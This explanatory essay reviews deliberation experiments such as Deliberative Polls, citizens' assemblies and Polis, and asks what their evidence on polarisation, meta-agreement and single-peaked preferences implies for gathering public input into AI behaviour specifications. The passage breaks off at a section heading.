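# What deliberation experiments show about gathering values from a divided public for AI

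## What do deliberation experiments test, and why do AI developers care?

In a deliberation experiment, researchers bring ordinary people together, give them balanced information about a public issue, let them discuss it, and measure whether their opinions change. Political scientists designed these experiments to find out whether citizens can reason together about politics and whether doing so changes anything. Since 2023, some AI companies have borrowed from these methods to learn how the public thinks a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, should behave.

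The public often disagrees about how an AI model should behave. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it thinks abortion should be legal. The model can decline to give an opinion, set out both sides, or state a view. Each option has sensible defenders. People who want the model to decline may worry about one company's product influencing millions of voters. Others may find a refusal useless and think a fair summary would help the user decide. Still others may find both responses evasive, because the user asked a direct question and a model that leans one way should say so. The developer has to choose how the model will respond despite this disagreement.

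### How a written document shapes a model

Developers increasingly settle such questions in a behaviour specification, a document stating how a model should act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a constitution. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

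OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target. Staff train models toward it and then test them against it, partly with scenarios that cover as many of its claims as possible. The text is usually up to three months ahead of the models' behavior. Training can lag behind a revision or teach something nobody intended, and it can never cover every situation. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic likewise give their document a crucial role in training and acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI writes mainly for humans, while Askell and colleagues write for Claude and generally prefer explaining what to weigh over laying down rules.

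Both documents contain a few fixed prohibitions and a much larger body of defaults, which are what the model does when nobody has told it otherwise. OpenAI makes some defaults easier to override than others. Hints in the conversation can override a default about tone, but only an explicit instruction can override the default of objectivity. Askell and colleagues let operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, switch off balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example in an app for debate practice.

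The two companies take fairly similar positions on political questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and its *Intellectual freedom by design* describes the aim as helping users explore several perspectives. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The journalist Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the new text lets the model take a side when asked but says it should otherwise approach questions objectively. Askell and colleagues want Claude to lean toward balanced information and generally not to volunteer political opinions, like most professionals who deal with the public.

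The default matters even when users can override it, because it applies to everyone who gives no instruction, including people who don't know they can change it. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the model the same message, because the model's way of responding is then closer to a policy than to an individual choice. Of 1,000 people who ask about abortion, some will be deciding how to vote, some will want points to use in an argument, and some will be pregnant, so no single way of answering suits them all. Somebody also has to set a policy on how hard the default should be to override.

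More capable models will not solve the problem. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, and says it does not want to adjudicate morality for everyone. One response is collective alignment, which means gathering input from many people and using it to decide how an AI model should behave. A company can gather this input without using it to make the decision. OpenAI counts collective alignment among its channels for public feedback, but people from across the company approve the final text. It has surveyed the public about model behaviour, as Anthropic did in its Collective Constitutional AI project. Constantin reports that, with the October revision, OpenAI again asked people where they disagree.

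### Why a poll may not be enough

The cheapest way to consult the public is to poll it. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) grant that a good random poll serves political equality, by which they mean counting everyone's preferences equally. But they object that the typical respondent has barely thought about the question before being asked. This objection applies with some force to polls about chatbots, because far fewer people can have a firm position on how software should discuss abortion than on abortion itself.

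Deliberation is meant as the remedy. It is structured discussion in which people hear balanced information and opposing reasons before giving a view. Fishkin and Luskin set five conditions for it:

- Participants back their arguments with reasonably accurate facts.
- They meet arguments with counter-arguments.
- They talk and listen with civility.
- They judge an argument on its merits, whoever makes it.
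- Every view that a significant part of the population holds gets attention.

These are rules of procedure. Nobody has to reason from shared principles, and nobody has to agree at the end.

Critics doubt that public deliberation is worthwhile, for reasons that partly contradict one another, and the experiments test many of their predictions. Fishkin and Luskin call some of these critics "defeatists", who think the public too ignorant and confused to consult. If they are right, participants should learn little, which researchers can check with factual questions. "Extenuationists" hold that people already get close to their informed opinions through simple cues, so a weekend of discussion should barely change their views. "Alarmists" expect opinions to change for the worse, because socially advantaged participants will dominate the discussion and majorities within each small group will grow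 larger and more extreme just because they began as majorities. Researchers can test this by comparing opinions before and after discussion, within each group and across social backgrounds.

### What the participants actually do

A Deliberative Poll is a mini-public, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to resemble a population. Its members answer the same private questionnaire before and after deliberating. According to Fishkin and Luskin, it begins much like an ordinary poll. Researchers draw a random sample and interview its members before inviting them to take part. Fishkin and Luskin reject volunteers and quotas at the sampling stage because only random selection gives everybody the same chance of being chosen and lets researchers calculate a margin of error. People can decline the invitation, so the researchers compare those who attend with those who don't.

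Those who accept receive a briefing document that gives the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks it for balance and accuracy. For the chatbot question, the board might include representatives of an AI company and campaigners from both sides of the abortion debate. Over the next few weeks, participants tend to follow the news more closely and discuss the subject at home, mostly with people like themselves.

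The event usually lasts a weekend. Participants alternate between plenary sessions and small groups, which the organisers assign at random. In each small group, a trained moderator encourages shy participants, restrains talkative ones, and makes sure that every major argument in the briefing comes up. Each group also drafts questions, which its members put to a panel of experts and policymakers with differing views. At the end, everyone fills in the questionnaire again. The organisers don't ask for a group verdict, so the results are two sets of individual answers.

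A citizens' assembly is also a mini-public, but it meets over several days or months and issues joint recommendations. A government or another public body usually sets the question. Organisers invite randomly chosen households, then hold a second lottery among those who say yes, balanced by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. This balancing resembles the quotas that Fishkin and Luskin avoid, but it makes a small group visibly resemble the country. Members first hear from experts, advocates and people whom the issue affects. They then discuss the evidence at facilitated tables, draft proposals, amend one another's wording, and vote. Their report goes to the body that commissioned it, which may or may not have promised to respond.

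Because it needs a common text, an assembly on chatbots would have to go beyond recording that its members differ about the abortion question and find a sentence that enough of them could vote for, such as "the model should give balanced information unless the user explicitly asks for its view".

On Polis, an online platform, the organisers post a question and a few short statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit new statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone else's. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Many cells stay empty because few people vote on every statement. The software then sorts people with similar voting patterns into opinion groups and identifies which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

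Participants in a Deliberative Poll or a citizens' assembly exchange reasons. Polis on its own collects opinions, as an ordinary survey does. A Polis statement can contain a reason ("it should decline, because the company has its own interests"), but nobody has to answer it, and a person who votes against it need not explain why. Polis does allow large numbers of people to take part, and it gives them some freedom to raise points the organisers hadn't thought of. Organisers can also take its results into a face-to-face meeting, where participants can deliberate.

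### Three kinds of agreement

Whichever format they use, organisers may announce that people agreed. That can mean at least three things, which look different in the data. In the invented example below, 100 people rank the three options for the abortion question before and after deliberating.

| Ranking, best to worst | Before | After, with substantive agreement | After, with meta-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
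| Decline, both sides, state a view | 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Decline, state a view, both sides | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Both sides, decline, state a view | 16 | 38 | 16 |
| Both sides, state a view, decline | 17 | 37 | 17 |
| State a view, both sides, decline | 19 | 9 | 31 |
| State a view, decline, both sides | 14 | 4 | 2 |

Substantive agreement is agreement on what should be done. At the start, first choices split almost evenly, with 34 people for declining and 33 for each of the other options. In the third column, 75 people put "both sides" first. A developer could write "both sides" into a specification and truthfully say that most participants wanted it.

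Meta-agreement is agreement on what a dispute is about, without agreement on the answer. Fishkin and Luskin describe it as people agreeing "about what they are agreeing or disagreeing about". In the last column, no option has gained or lost first choices, so a survey of favourites alone would show no change, but the lower rankings have changed. Beforehand, 28 people put "both sides" last, perhaps because they saw a show of balance as the worst kind of evasion and wanted the model either to speak plainly or to stay out of it. Afterwards, only four did. Nearly everyone now seems to place the options on one scale, from least to most influence over the user, and to like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Political scientists call this pattern single-peaked preferences. The developer still has no majority, but it has learned that people are disagreeing about influence, and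 that "both sides" is now the first or second choice of 96 people out of 100.

Surface consensus occurs when people endorse a shared statement or verdict but still disagree about concrete cases. Here, 95 people could endorse the sentence "The model should be fair and respect users' right to make up their own minds" while the rankings stayed exactly as they were in the "before" column. The sentence fits all three options, because declining leaves users to think for themselves, summarising both sides gives them material to think with, and giving a frank opinion treats them as adults who can reject it. To find the conflict, researchers have to ask the same people about particular conversations, such as what the model should do when a user says "just tell me which side is right", or when a user who has already had one refusal asks again. If the answers vary widely, their agreement on the sentence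 settles very little about how the model should behave.

Specifications themselves run this risk. OpenAI tells its drafters that the Model Spec "should sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and reports that its contributors often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. That is encouraging, although colleagues at one company are much easier to bring together than a divided public. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that few people would disagree with the five values in the October revision, and that these values frequently conflict. He also complains that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in a hard case. If he is right, OpenAI would learn almost nothing about the abortion question from wide public approval of the five values.

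### Why the design needs a control group and private answers

Suppose that during a Deliberative Poll on chatbots the share of participants who want the model to decline rises from 34 to 50 per cent. It would be tempting to credit the discussion. But perhaps, in the same weeks, newspapers reported that a popular chatbot had endorsed a candidate, and opinion shifted everywhere. For this reason many Deliberative Polls, according to Fishkin and Luskin, add a control group, a separate random sample whose members answer the questions but do not deliberate. If support for declining rose from 34 to 46 per cent in that group, the estimated effect of deliberating is

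(50 − 34) − (46 − 34) = 4 percentage points,

and most of the apparent change came from the news.

Fishkin and Luskin rightly call these groups "quasi" controls. The participants agreed to spend a weekend on politics, while the control sample includes people who would have refused, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The comparison also does not show which part of the experience caused any change. Fishkin and Luskin count everything from recruitment to the end of the weekend as the treatment, including the briefing document and the weeks of talk at home as well as the discussion with strangers.

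Private questionnaires help distinguish a change of mind from a wish to avoid an argument. A participant who raises her hand in front of a moderator and a dozen new acquaintances may be doing it for either reason, and answering alone removes much of that pressure. The first and second questionnaires also need the same wording and the same privacy, or a change in the setting will look like a change of opinion. Individual answers also show how divided the group is, which a joint recommendation can hide, since a unanimous group and one split 51 to 49 can give a developer the same recommendation.

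## Do divided people move closer together when they deliberate?

The strongest evidence that they do comes from America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) predicted that a well-designed event would bring partisans closer together, because many had never had to take the other side's case seriously and would probably move once they did. There were also good reasons to expect failure, since partisans tend to accept arguments for their own side and look for holes in the rest, and group discussion can push people further in the direction they already lean. The researchers write that some of the results surprised them despite their prediction.

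### America in One Room

The research organisation NORC recruited the participants and a control group of 844 voters from its nationally representative survey panel. Everyone rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). In Dallas, the participants deliberated in groups of about 13, and all but three stayed to the end and rated the proposals again. The control group's ratings barely changed over the same period.

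Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 proposals that they class as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats began at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans began at the other. Most people in each party who took a position on these proposals were also on the same side as their party's extremes. The table gives the average ratings for nine of the 26, with each figure rounded separately.

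| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
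| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4 → 6.5 | 4.6 → 4.6 | 1.7 → 1.9 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |
| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |

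Some of these changes were large. Republican support for rejoining the trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 per cent, and Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

According to the published averages, the gap between the parties shrank on 23 of the 26 proposals, although Fishkin and colleagues count 22. They count 19 as statistically significant, including the trade agreement, where the narrowing was not significant but both parties ended up in favour. The count is 20 when measured against the control group. The gap grew on the Green New Deal, oil and gas, and capital gains, but each increase could easily be due to chance.

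The average gap between the two parties across all 26 proposals fell from about 3.9 points to about 3.0. The party averages ended on the same side of the midpoint on nine proposals. On the other 17, including repealing the Affordable Care Act, one party still leaned in favour and the other against.

The two parties' averages also seldom moved towards each other. On 19 of the 26 proposals, both moved in the same direction, which looks more like persuasion on individual issues than compromise. Any narrowing on those proposals happened because one party moved further than the other. On refugees, Democrats moved away from the midpoint and Republicans moved in the same direction. On the minimum wage, support fell in both parties, but much more among Democrats. In the six cases where the averages did move towards each other, at most one party's movement was statistically significant.

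People who started at 0 or 10 moved inwards, on average, on all 26 proposals. That alone would mean little, because people at the end of a scale can only move inwards. But the control group had the same limit, and Fishkin and colleagues still found a significant difference between the two groups on all 26 proposals.

The result may not extend to questions that don't yet divide people by party. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were not classed as extremely polarised, perhaps because they had less of a gap to close. Many questions about how a chatbot should behave are probably more like those 21 proposals than like repealing Obamacare.

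### What was left a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020, in October, and after the November election. For the July comparison, they averaged each person's answers to the 26 polarised questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Immediately after the Dallas event, participants who had started out more conservative had moved left, and those who had started out more liberal had moved right. Ten months later, both sets of participants had moved much of the way back to where they started.

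On immigration, the average participant went from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 by July. On the economy, participants moved to the right, from an average of 4.26 to 4.79, and then fell back to 4.34. When Fishkin and colleagues compared these changes with those in the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to "wash out".

They argue that this does not matter for a public consultation, whose purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is a fair defence when a government needs to make a single decision on a set date. It is weaker for a behaviour specification, which stays in force after the consultation ends. If a company wrote the post-weekend opinion into its rules, many participants might no longer hold it by the following summer. However, the ten months included a pandemic and the start of an unusually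 bitter campaign, so opinions might last longer in a calmer year.

Participants also differed from the control group in how they planned to vote, which was the bigger surprise. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points. In the control group, Biden's lead was under four points, close to the actual result. Fishkin and colleagues attributed the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, felt more strongly that their political opinions deserved a hearing, and had gained more general political knowledge by July.

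Part of that lead, however, probably existed before the event in Dallas. The participants began about a third of a point more liberal than the control group, with five percentage points fewer Republicans and more university graduates. Fishkin and colleagues tried to account for this by predicting each participant's vote from answers given before the event, including opinions of both candidates. Their model still underestimated support for Biden, mainly among people who had started slightly left of centre. But they estimated that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points, while his share among participants was 15 points higher than in the control group. Deliberation may well have changed some votes, but comparing 28 points with four is a poor way to estimate how many. A swing to one candidate also doesn't mean that supporters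 of the two parties moved closer together.

### Pennsylvania in 2025

The organisers have since run more polls in the series, including one on democratic reform and one with first-time voters. In June 2025, 175 registered Pennsylvania voters met in Philadelphia and answered questions about 65 proposals before and after deliberating. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* quotes Fishkin as saying that the participants "consistently depolarized" on the issues that dominate cable news.

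The party figures in the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) are more mixed. The table gives the percentage in favour and the gap in percentage points.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Taiwan if China invades | 30 → 69 | 42 → 72 | 12 → 3 |
| Fund community land trusts for affordable housing | 81 → 55 | 54 → 44 | 27 → 11 |
| Offer at least 11 days of early voting in person | 80 → 86 | 43 → 57 | 37 → 29 |
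| Give every newborn a state-funded bond | 57 → 50 | 32 → 18 | 25 → 32 |
| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 41 → 69 | 9 → 29 | 32 → 40 |
| Legalise "granny units" | 55 → 75 | 56 → 62 | 1 → 13 |
| Give rural hospitals grants to hire staff | 89 → 97 | 83 → 72 | 6 → 25 |

The result on low-skilled visas does not fit Fishkin's verdict well. Overall support rose from 25 to 50 per cent, which the announcement lists as a key finding, but the gap between the parties grew and most Republicans still did not support the proposal. The parties moved in opposite directions on the hospital grants. Support for the newborns' bond fell in both parties, as it had in Dallas, but this time the gap between them widened.

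Any single row is weak evidence on its own, because the party groups within a sample of 175 are small and a change of seven or eight points in a gap could be noise. The experiment had a control group of 502, but the Deliberative Democracy Lab's summary does not compare the control group's changes with the participants' changes.

Some of the agreement at the end of the weekend already existed at the start. Term limits for state legislators had 78 per cent support before and after. According to PBS News' *Despite political divide, Americans often 'speak in one voice'* (2026), researchers have found that Americans agree on more than 100 policies, including some on tough topics. If both parties back a proposal after deliberating, researchers need the first questionnaire to tell whether deliberation contributed. People can also move closer together on one proposal without coming to share a favourite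 among several, and older Deliberative Polls usually failed to produce a shared favourite.

### Liking the other side more

Apart from any change in their policy views, participants in these polls also came to feel better about their opponents. In Dallas, everyone rated both parties on a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 degrees and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while ratings in the control group stayed at about 20. These are large changes, but Democrats still rated their own party at 74 degrees and Republicans rated theirs at 66.

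The people with the most extreme opinions warmed the most to the other party. Among Republicans who had given an extreme answer to at least 16 of the 26 questions, the rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29 degrees, although there were only ten such Republicans. Among the 13 Democrats who had given no extreme answers, the rating of Republicans rose by three degrees.

Fishkin and colleagues explain this through the contact hypothesis, the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that prejudice falls when groups meet as equals and work together towards a common goal with institutional support. The small groups in Dallas had to agree on questions for the experts, and working on this shared task could have made people like one another more, whether or not anyone changed their mind about taxes. The warmth lasted little better than the changes in policy views, and it too had faded by July 2020.

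In Pennsylvania, the share who said they respected their strongest opponents' point of view rose from 72 to 91 per cent, and willingness to compromise rose from 81 to 89 per cent. Fewer agreed that those opponents "have good reasons", even if there are better ones on the other side, but that share also rose, from 30 to 45 per cent. Over the same weekend, the parties moved further apart on low-skilled visas. An AI developer that finds its participants respect one another more after deliberating therefore still does not know which rule they would accept.

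### Where the divisions run deeper than party

In divided societies with a history of violence, people may doubt that the other side's arguments are sincere. Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberating across Deep Divides*, studied a Deliberative Poll held in Omagh, Northern Ireland, on 27 January 2007. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland* describes it as the first in a deeply divided society. A random sample of Protestant and Catholic parents discussed the future of local schools, a sensitive subject because most children attended school with their own community.

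Afterwards, each community saw the other as more trustworthy and more open to reason, according to Fishkin and colleagues. Support for some forms of sharing between schools also rose significantly, according to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. Universities write these case studies to show the impact of their own work, so the case studies are not neutral. Still, the evidence from Omagh suggests that feelings warmed and views on policy shifted somewhat.

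This evidence comes from a minority of the people the researchers first interviewed. ARK (2018), a Northern Irish research centre, reports 565 people in the first sample and 121 in the sample after deliberation. Participedia, an online record of public participation projects, puts attendance at 127. Parents willing to spend a Saturday discussing schools with the other community may have been easier to bring together than those who stayed at home.

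Later work in Northern Ireland makes that worry more concrete. Ohio State's IDEA (2024), an institute that studies democratic engagement, held an online-era town meeting about the region's government. It drew people of every background but appealed especially to those who identified as neither Nationalist nor Unionist. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, which can correct the share of Unionists but not any differences between the Unionists who came and those who didn't.

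How much people change their minds also depends on the subject. *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?* compares one Northern Irish mini-public on social policy with another on the region's long-term constitutional status, the question at the root of the conflict. Participants rated the quality of the constitutional discussion higher, which the researchers had not expected, but reported significantly less change in their own opinions.

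In Belgium, the political scientists Didier Caluwaerts and Kris Deschouwer compared discussion groups that mixed Dutch and French speakers with groups that shared a language. They found that the quality of deliberation was higher in the mixed groups. This suggests that people from opposing communities can deliberate well together, but it doesn't show whether their positions moved closer.

### Was it the discussion?

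Comparing the Dallas participants with the control group can't show whether information alone would have changed their opinions as much, because nobody received the briefing without attending the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues respond that when researchers tested the parts of earlier Deliberative Polls separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that information alone would not have been enough in Dallas, but those tests took place in other polls on other subjects.

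Self-selection is harder to dismiss, because no control group can show how deliberation would have affected people who would never have come. Fishkin and colleagues found that, before the event, participants were no more inclined than the control group to think that their opponents had good reasons, and were no better informed on five of seven questions of general political knowledge. This makes it less likely that the event attracted unusually open-minded people, though people willing to fly to Dallas for a weekend of political discussion are surely unusual in other ways.

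Opinion on all five of the polarised immigration proposals became more sympathetic to immigrants, which may also reflect bias in the briefing or the choice of experts. A general liberal bias would not explain why Democrats turned against the newborns' bond and became less supportive of the minimum wage. However, the design cannot rule out bias on one subject, because every participant received the same materials.

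Most of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. Fishkin invented the Deliberative Poll, and Helena, the organisation that convened the Dallas event with his team, also paid for the research. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making* warns that unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished and that overviews of the field do not always mention null or mixed findings. It cites the political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, who argue that real-life deliberation can inflame emotions, widen differences in power and lead to worse decisions. It also cites studies in which people came out of deliberation less confident that they could understand and influence politics, the reverse of what happened in Dallas.

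Different conditions may explain some of this conflict. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are writing about deliberation in real life, while the Dallas participants had trained moderators, balanced materials and private questionnaires. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) remarked that the Pennsylvania event was in a very controlled environment, unlike anything most voters regularly encounter. O'Flynn, who himself worked on the Omagh poll, concedes in *Deliberative Polling* that there is "some truth" to the political scientist Arthur Lupia's criticism that such polls help only under specific conditions and with fairly limited goals. An AI company that opens a comment page, or asks thousands of users to vote on statements, cannot assume it will get the same convergence.

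## Do they come to agree on what they disagree about?

On 17 of the 26 most polarised proposals in Dallas, Democrats and Republicans still leaned opposite ways after a weekend of discussion. People who remain divided like this may nevertheless agree on what the dispute is about, which is called meta-agreement. The main evidence for it comes from older Deliberative Polls in which participants ranked several options instead of rating one proposal at a time. Those rankings interested researchers because majority voting can give a group inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent.

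### How majority votes can go in a circle

Suppose nine people rank the three ways a chatbot could respond when a user asks whether abortion should be legal.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Decline | Both sides | State a view |
| Three | Both sides | State a view | Decline |
| Three | State a view | Decline | Both sides |

Six of the nine would rather the AI decline than give both sides, six would rather it give both sides than state a view, and six would rather it state a view than decline. Whichever option the developer chooses, two-thirds of the group would prefer the same alternative. This is a majority cycle, also known as Condorcet's paradox.

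If the developer holds the votes one after another, their order decides the result. For example, if the first vote is between declining and "both sides", declining wins but then loses to "state a view" in the second. Whichever option is left out of the first vote wins the second, so whoever sets the order can pick the winner. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) recounts that the political scientist William Riker argued that problems of this kind undermine the meaningfulness of democracy. Other researchers reply that cycles are rare in practice.

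Now suppose the last three people swap their second and third choices. They still want the model to state a view, but they now prefer a fair summary to a refusal. "Both sides" now beats declining by six votes to three, and it still beats "state a view" by the same margin. The cycle is gone, although first choices are still split 3–3–3.

The cycle has gone because all nine rankings are now single-peaked on one ordering: decline, both sides, state a view. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. The economist Duncan Black proved that when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences on the same ordering, the median person's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Here the median person is the fifth of the nine, whose favourite is "both sides". Black's result does not show whether a developer ought to adopt that option.

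Large groups almost never fit one ordering perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. Proximity to single-peakedness is

S = m/n,

where n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings are single-peaked on any one ordering. Before the swap, the last three people break the pattern if "both sides" is in the middle. If another option goes in the middle, a different three break it. So m is 6 and S is 6/9, or 2/3. After the swap, all nine fit and S is 1.

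With three options and no ties, S can't fall below 2/3, because at least one option comes last for no more than a third of the people. The minimum is 1/3 with four options and 2/15 with five. An S of 0.6 is therefore fairly high for four options, but with three it is possible only if some people are undecided. List and colleagues randomly generated a million sets of rankings for three options and found that the higher S was, the more often one option beat all the others.

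S also rises when people come to want the same thing. In the earlier example with 100 people, it rises from 0.72 to 0.96 in the column for meta-agreement, and to 0.92 in the column where 75 people come to favour "both sides". To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look at first choices as well.

### How discussion might line up the rankings

List and colleagues set out three steps by which meta-agreement could make preferences single-peaked:

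1. Participants settle on one issue dimension, a scale for comparing the options.
2. They place the options in the same order on that scale.
3. Each participant picks a favourite and likes the other options less as they get further from it in either direction.

Their example is electricity. Participants notice that some sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, and they learn that coal is at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal third, while someone who cares most about cost ranks them in the opposite order. The two disagree completely about what to build but agree that they are trading off cost against the environment.

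In the chatbot case, the scale might again be influence over the user, and each participant would decide how much of it is acceptable.

List and colleagues expected this process to have less effect on highly salient issues, which people have already argued about at home and at work. They expected it to have more effect among participants who learned a lot and on issues whose options have a natural order.

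### What happened on thirteen issues

They tested these predictions with nine Deliberative Polls. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of them, on how to meet future demand for power. In three of those six, participants also ranked broader goals, such as low cost and a clean environment. The other polls were about Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut.

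The table gives S and a measure of agreement on first choices. This measure is the sum of the squares of each option's share of first choices, so it equals 1 if everyone has the same favourite and 1/3 if first choices split evenly among three options. The initials stand for the Texas companies.

| Issue | Salience | Options | S, before → after | Agreement on first choices, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
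| Power supply, SWEPCO | Low | 4 | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.37 |
| Power supply, CPL | Low | 4 | 0.39 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.34 |
| Power supply, WTU | Low | 4 | 0.37 → 0.50 | 0.54 → 0.28 |
| Power supply, Entergy | Low | 4 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 0.44 → 0.41 |
| Power supply, HL&P | Low | 4 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| Power supply, SPS | Low | 4 | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.36 |
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | Low | 4 | 0.52 → 0.80 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
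| Power goals, SWEPCO | Moderate | 5 | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
| Power goals, CPL | Moderate | 4 | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| Power goals, WTU | Moderate | 5 | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.25 |
| Airport, New Haven | High | 3 | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.55 → 0.50 |
| Head of state, Australia | High | 3 | 0.83 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| Monarchy, Britain | High | 3 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.49 |

S rose by 0.101 on average. It rose on all ten issues of low or moderate salience, by an average of 0.134, but changed by an average of −0.006 on the three highly salient issues. List and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting S for its minimum, so the number of options does not explain the difference.

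Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. At CPL, 99 of the 146 participants with a recorded first choice favoured wind or solar power before deliberating. Afterwards, only 32 of 206 did, while 96 favoured conservation and 61 favoured new fossil fuel plants. The near-consensus was gone, but more of the participants' rankings now fitted a single ordering. A company that polled them only at the start would have reported broad agreement that disappeared after a weekend of discussion.

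The CPL figures also show a weakness in the result. In the second questionnaire, 60 more people had a recorded first choice than in the first. Someone without a first choice can't have single-peaked preferences under List and colleagues' definition, but is still counted in n. S can therefore rise just because undecided people make up their minds. This affects the power supply rankings at SWEPCO, CPL and WTU, where only about two-thirds of participants had a recorded first choice beforehand and at least 95 per cent did afterwards. In a rough calculation that leaves out people without a first choice, all three rises become small falls (at CPL, from 58 to 54 per cent), and the rise at Entergy disappears. The other six low- and moderate-salience issues still show clear rises, the largest being for sharing tax revenue, from 57 to 82 per cent.

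On all thirteen issues, one option already beat every other before the discussion, so none of these groups had a majority cycle for deliberation to remove. The argument that deliberation protects against cycles therefore rests on the theory and the simulated rankings. The possibility that participants had come to see the dispute in the same terms is more useful to a developer.

### Who came into line

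On the ten issues with enough factual questions, List and colleagues split the participants into those who knew more at the end and those who knew less. S rose by an average of 0.147 in the better-informed half and 0.052 in the other half, and it rose more in the better-informed half on all ten issues.

On the three salient issues, S rose by 0.081 among the better-informed half and fell by 0.106 among the other half, which is why the overall average barely changed. In Australia, participants ranked a directly elected president, a president appointed by parliament, and the Queen. Before deliberation, the ordering that fitted the most people had the elected president in the middle. Afterwards, it had the appointed president in the middle. Many less-informed participants seem to have kept rankings that fitted the old ordering, and S in that half fell from 0.86 to 0.68.

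The same participants had moved towards agreement on the answer. First choices for the option of an appointed president rose from 69 to 209, making it the majority winner. Researchers found no such change when they re-interviewed people who had declined to take part, or in a fresh national sample. On this salient issue, deliberation changed many people's favourite without making their rankings fit together better.

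The split by knowledge is suggestive, but nobody assigned participants to learn more or less. The better-informed half may have had more education or more interest in politics, and either could have helped them organise their preferences. However, List and colleagues report essentially the same results when they use measured learning instead of final knowledge.

### Changing the order of discussion

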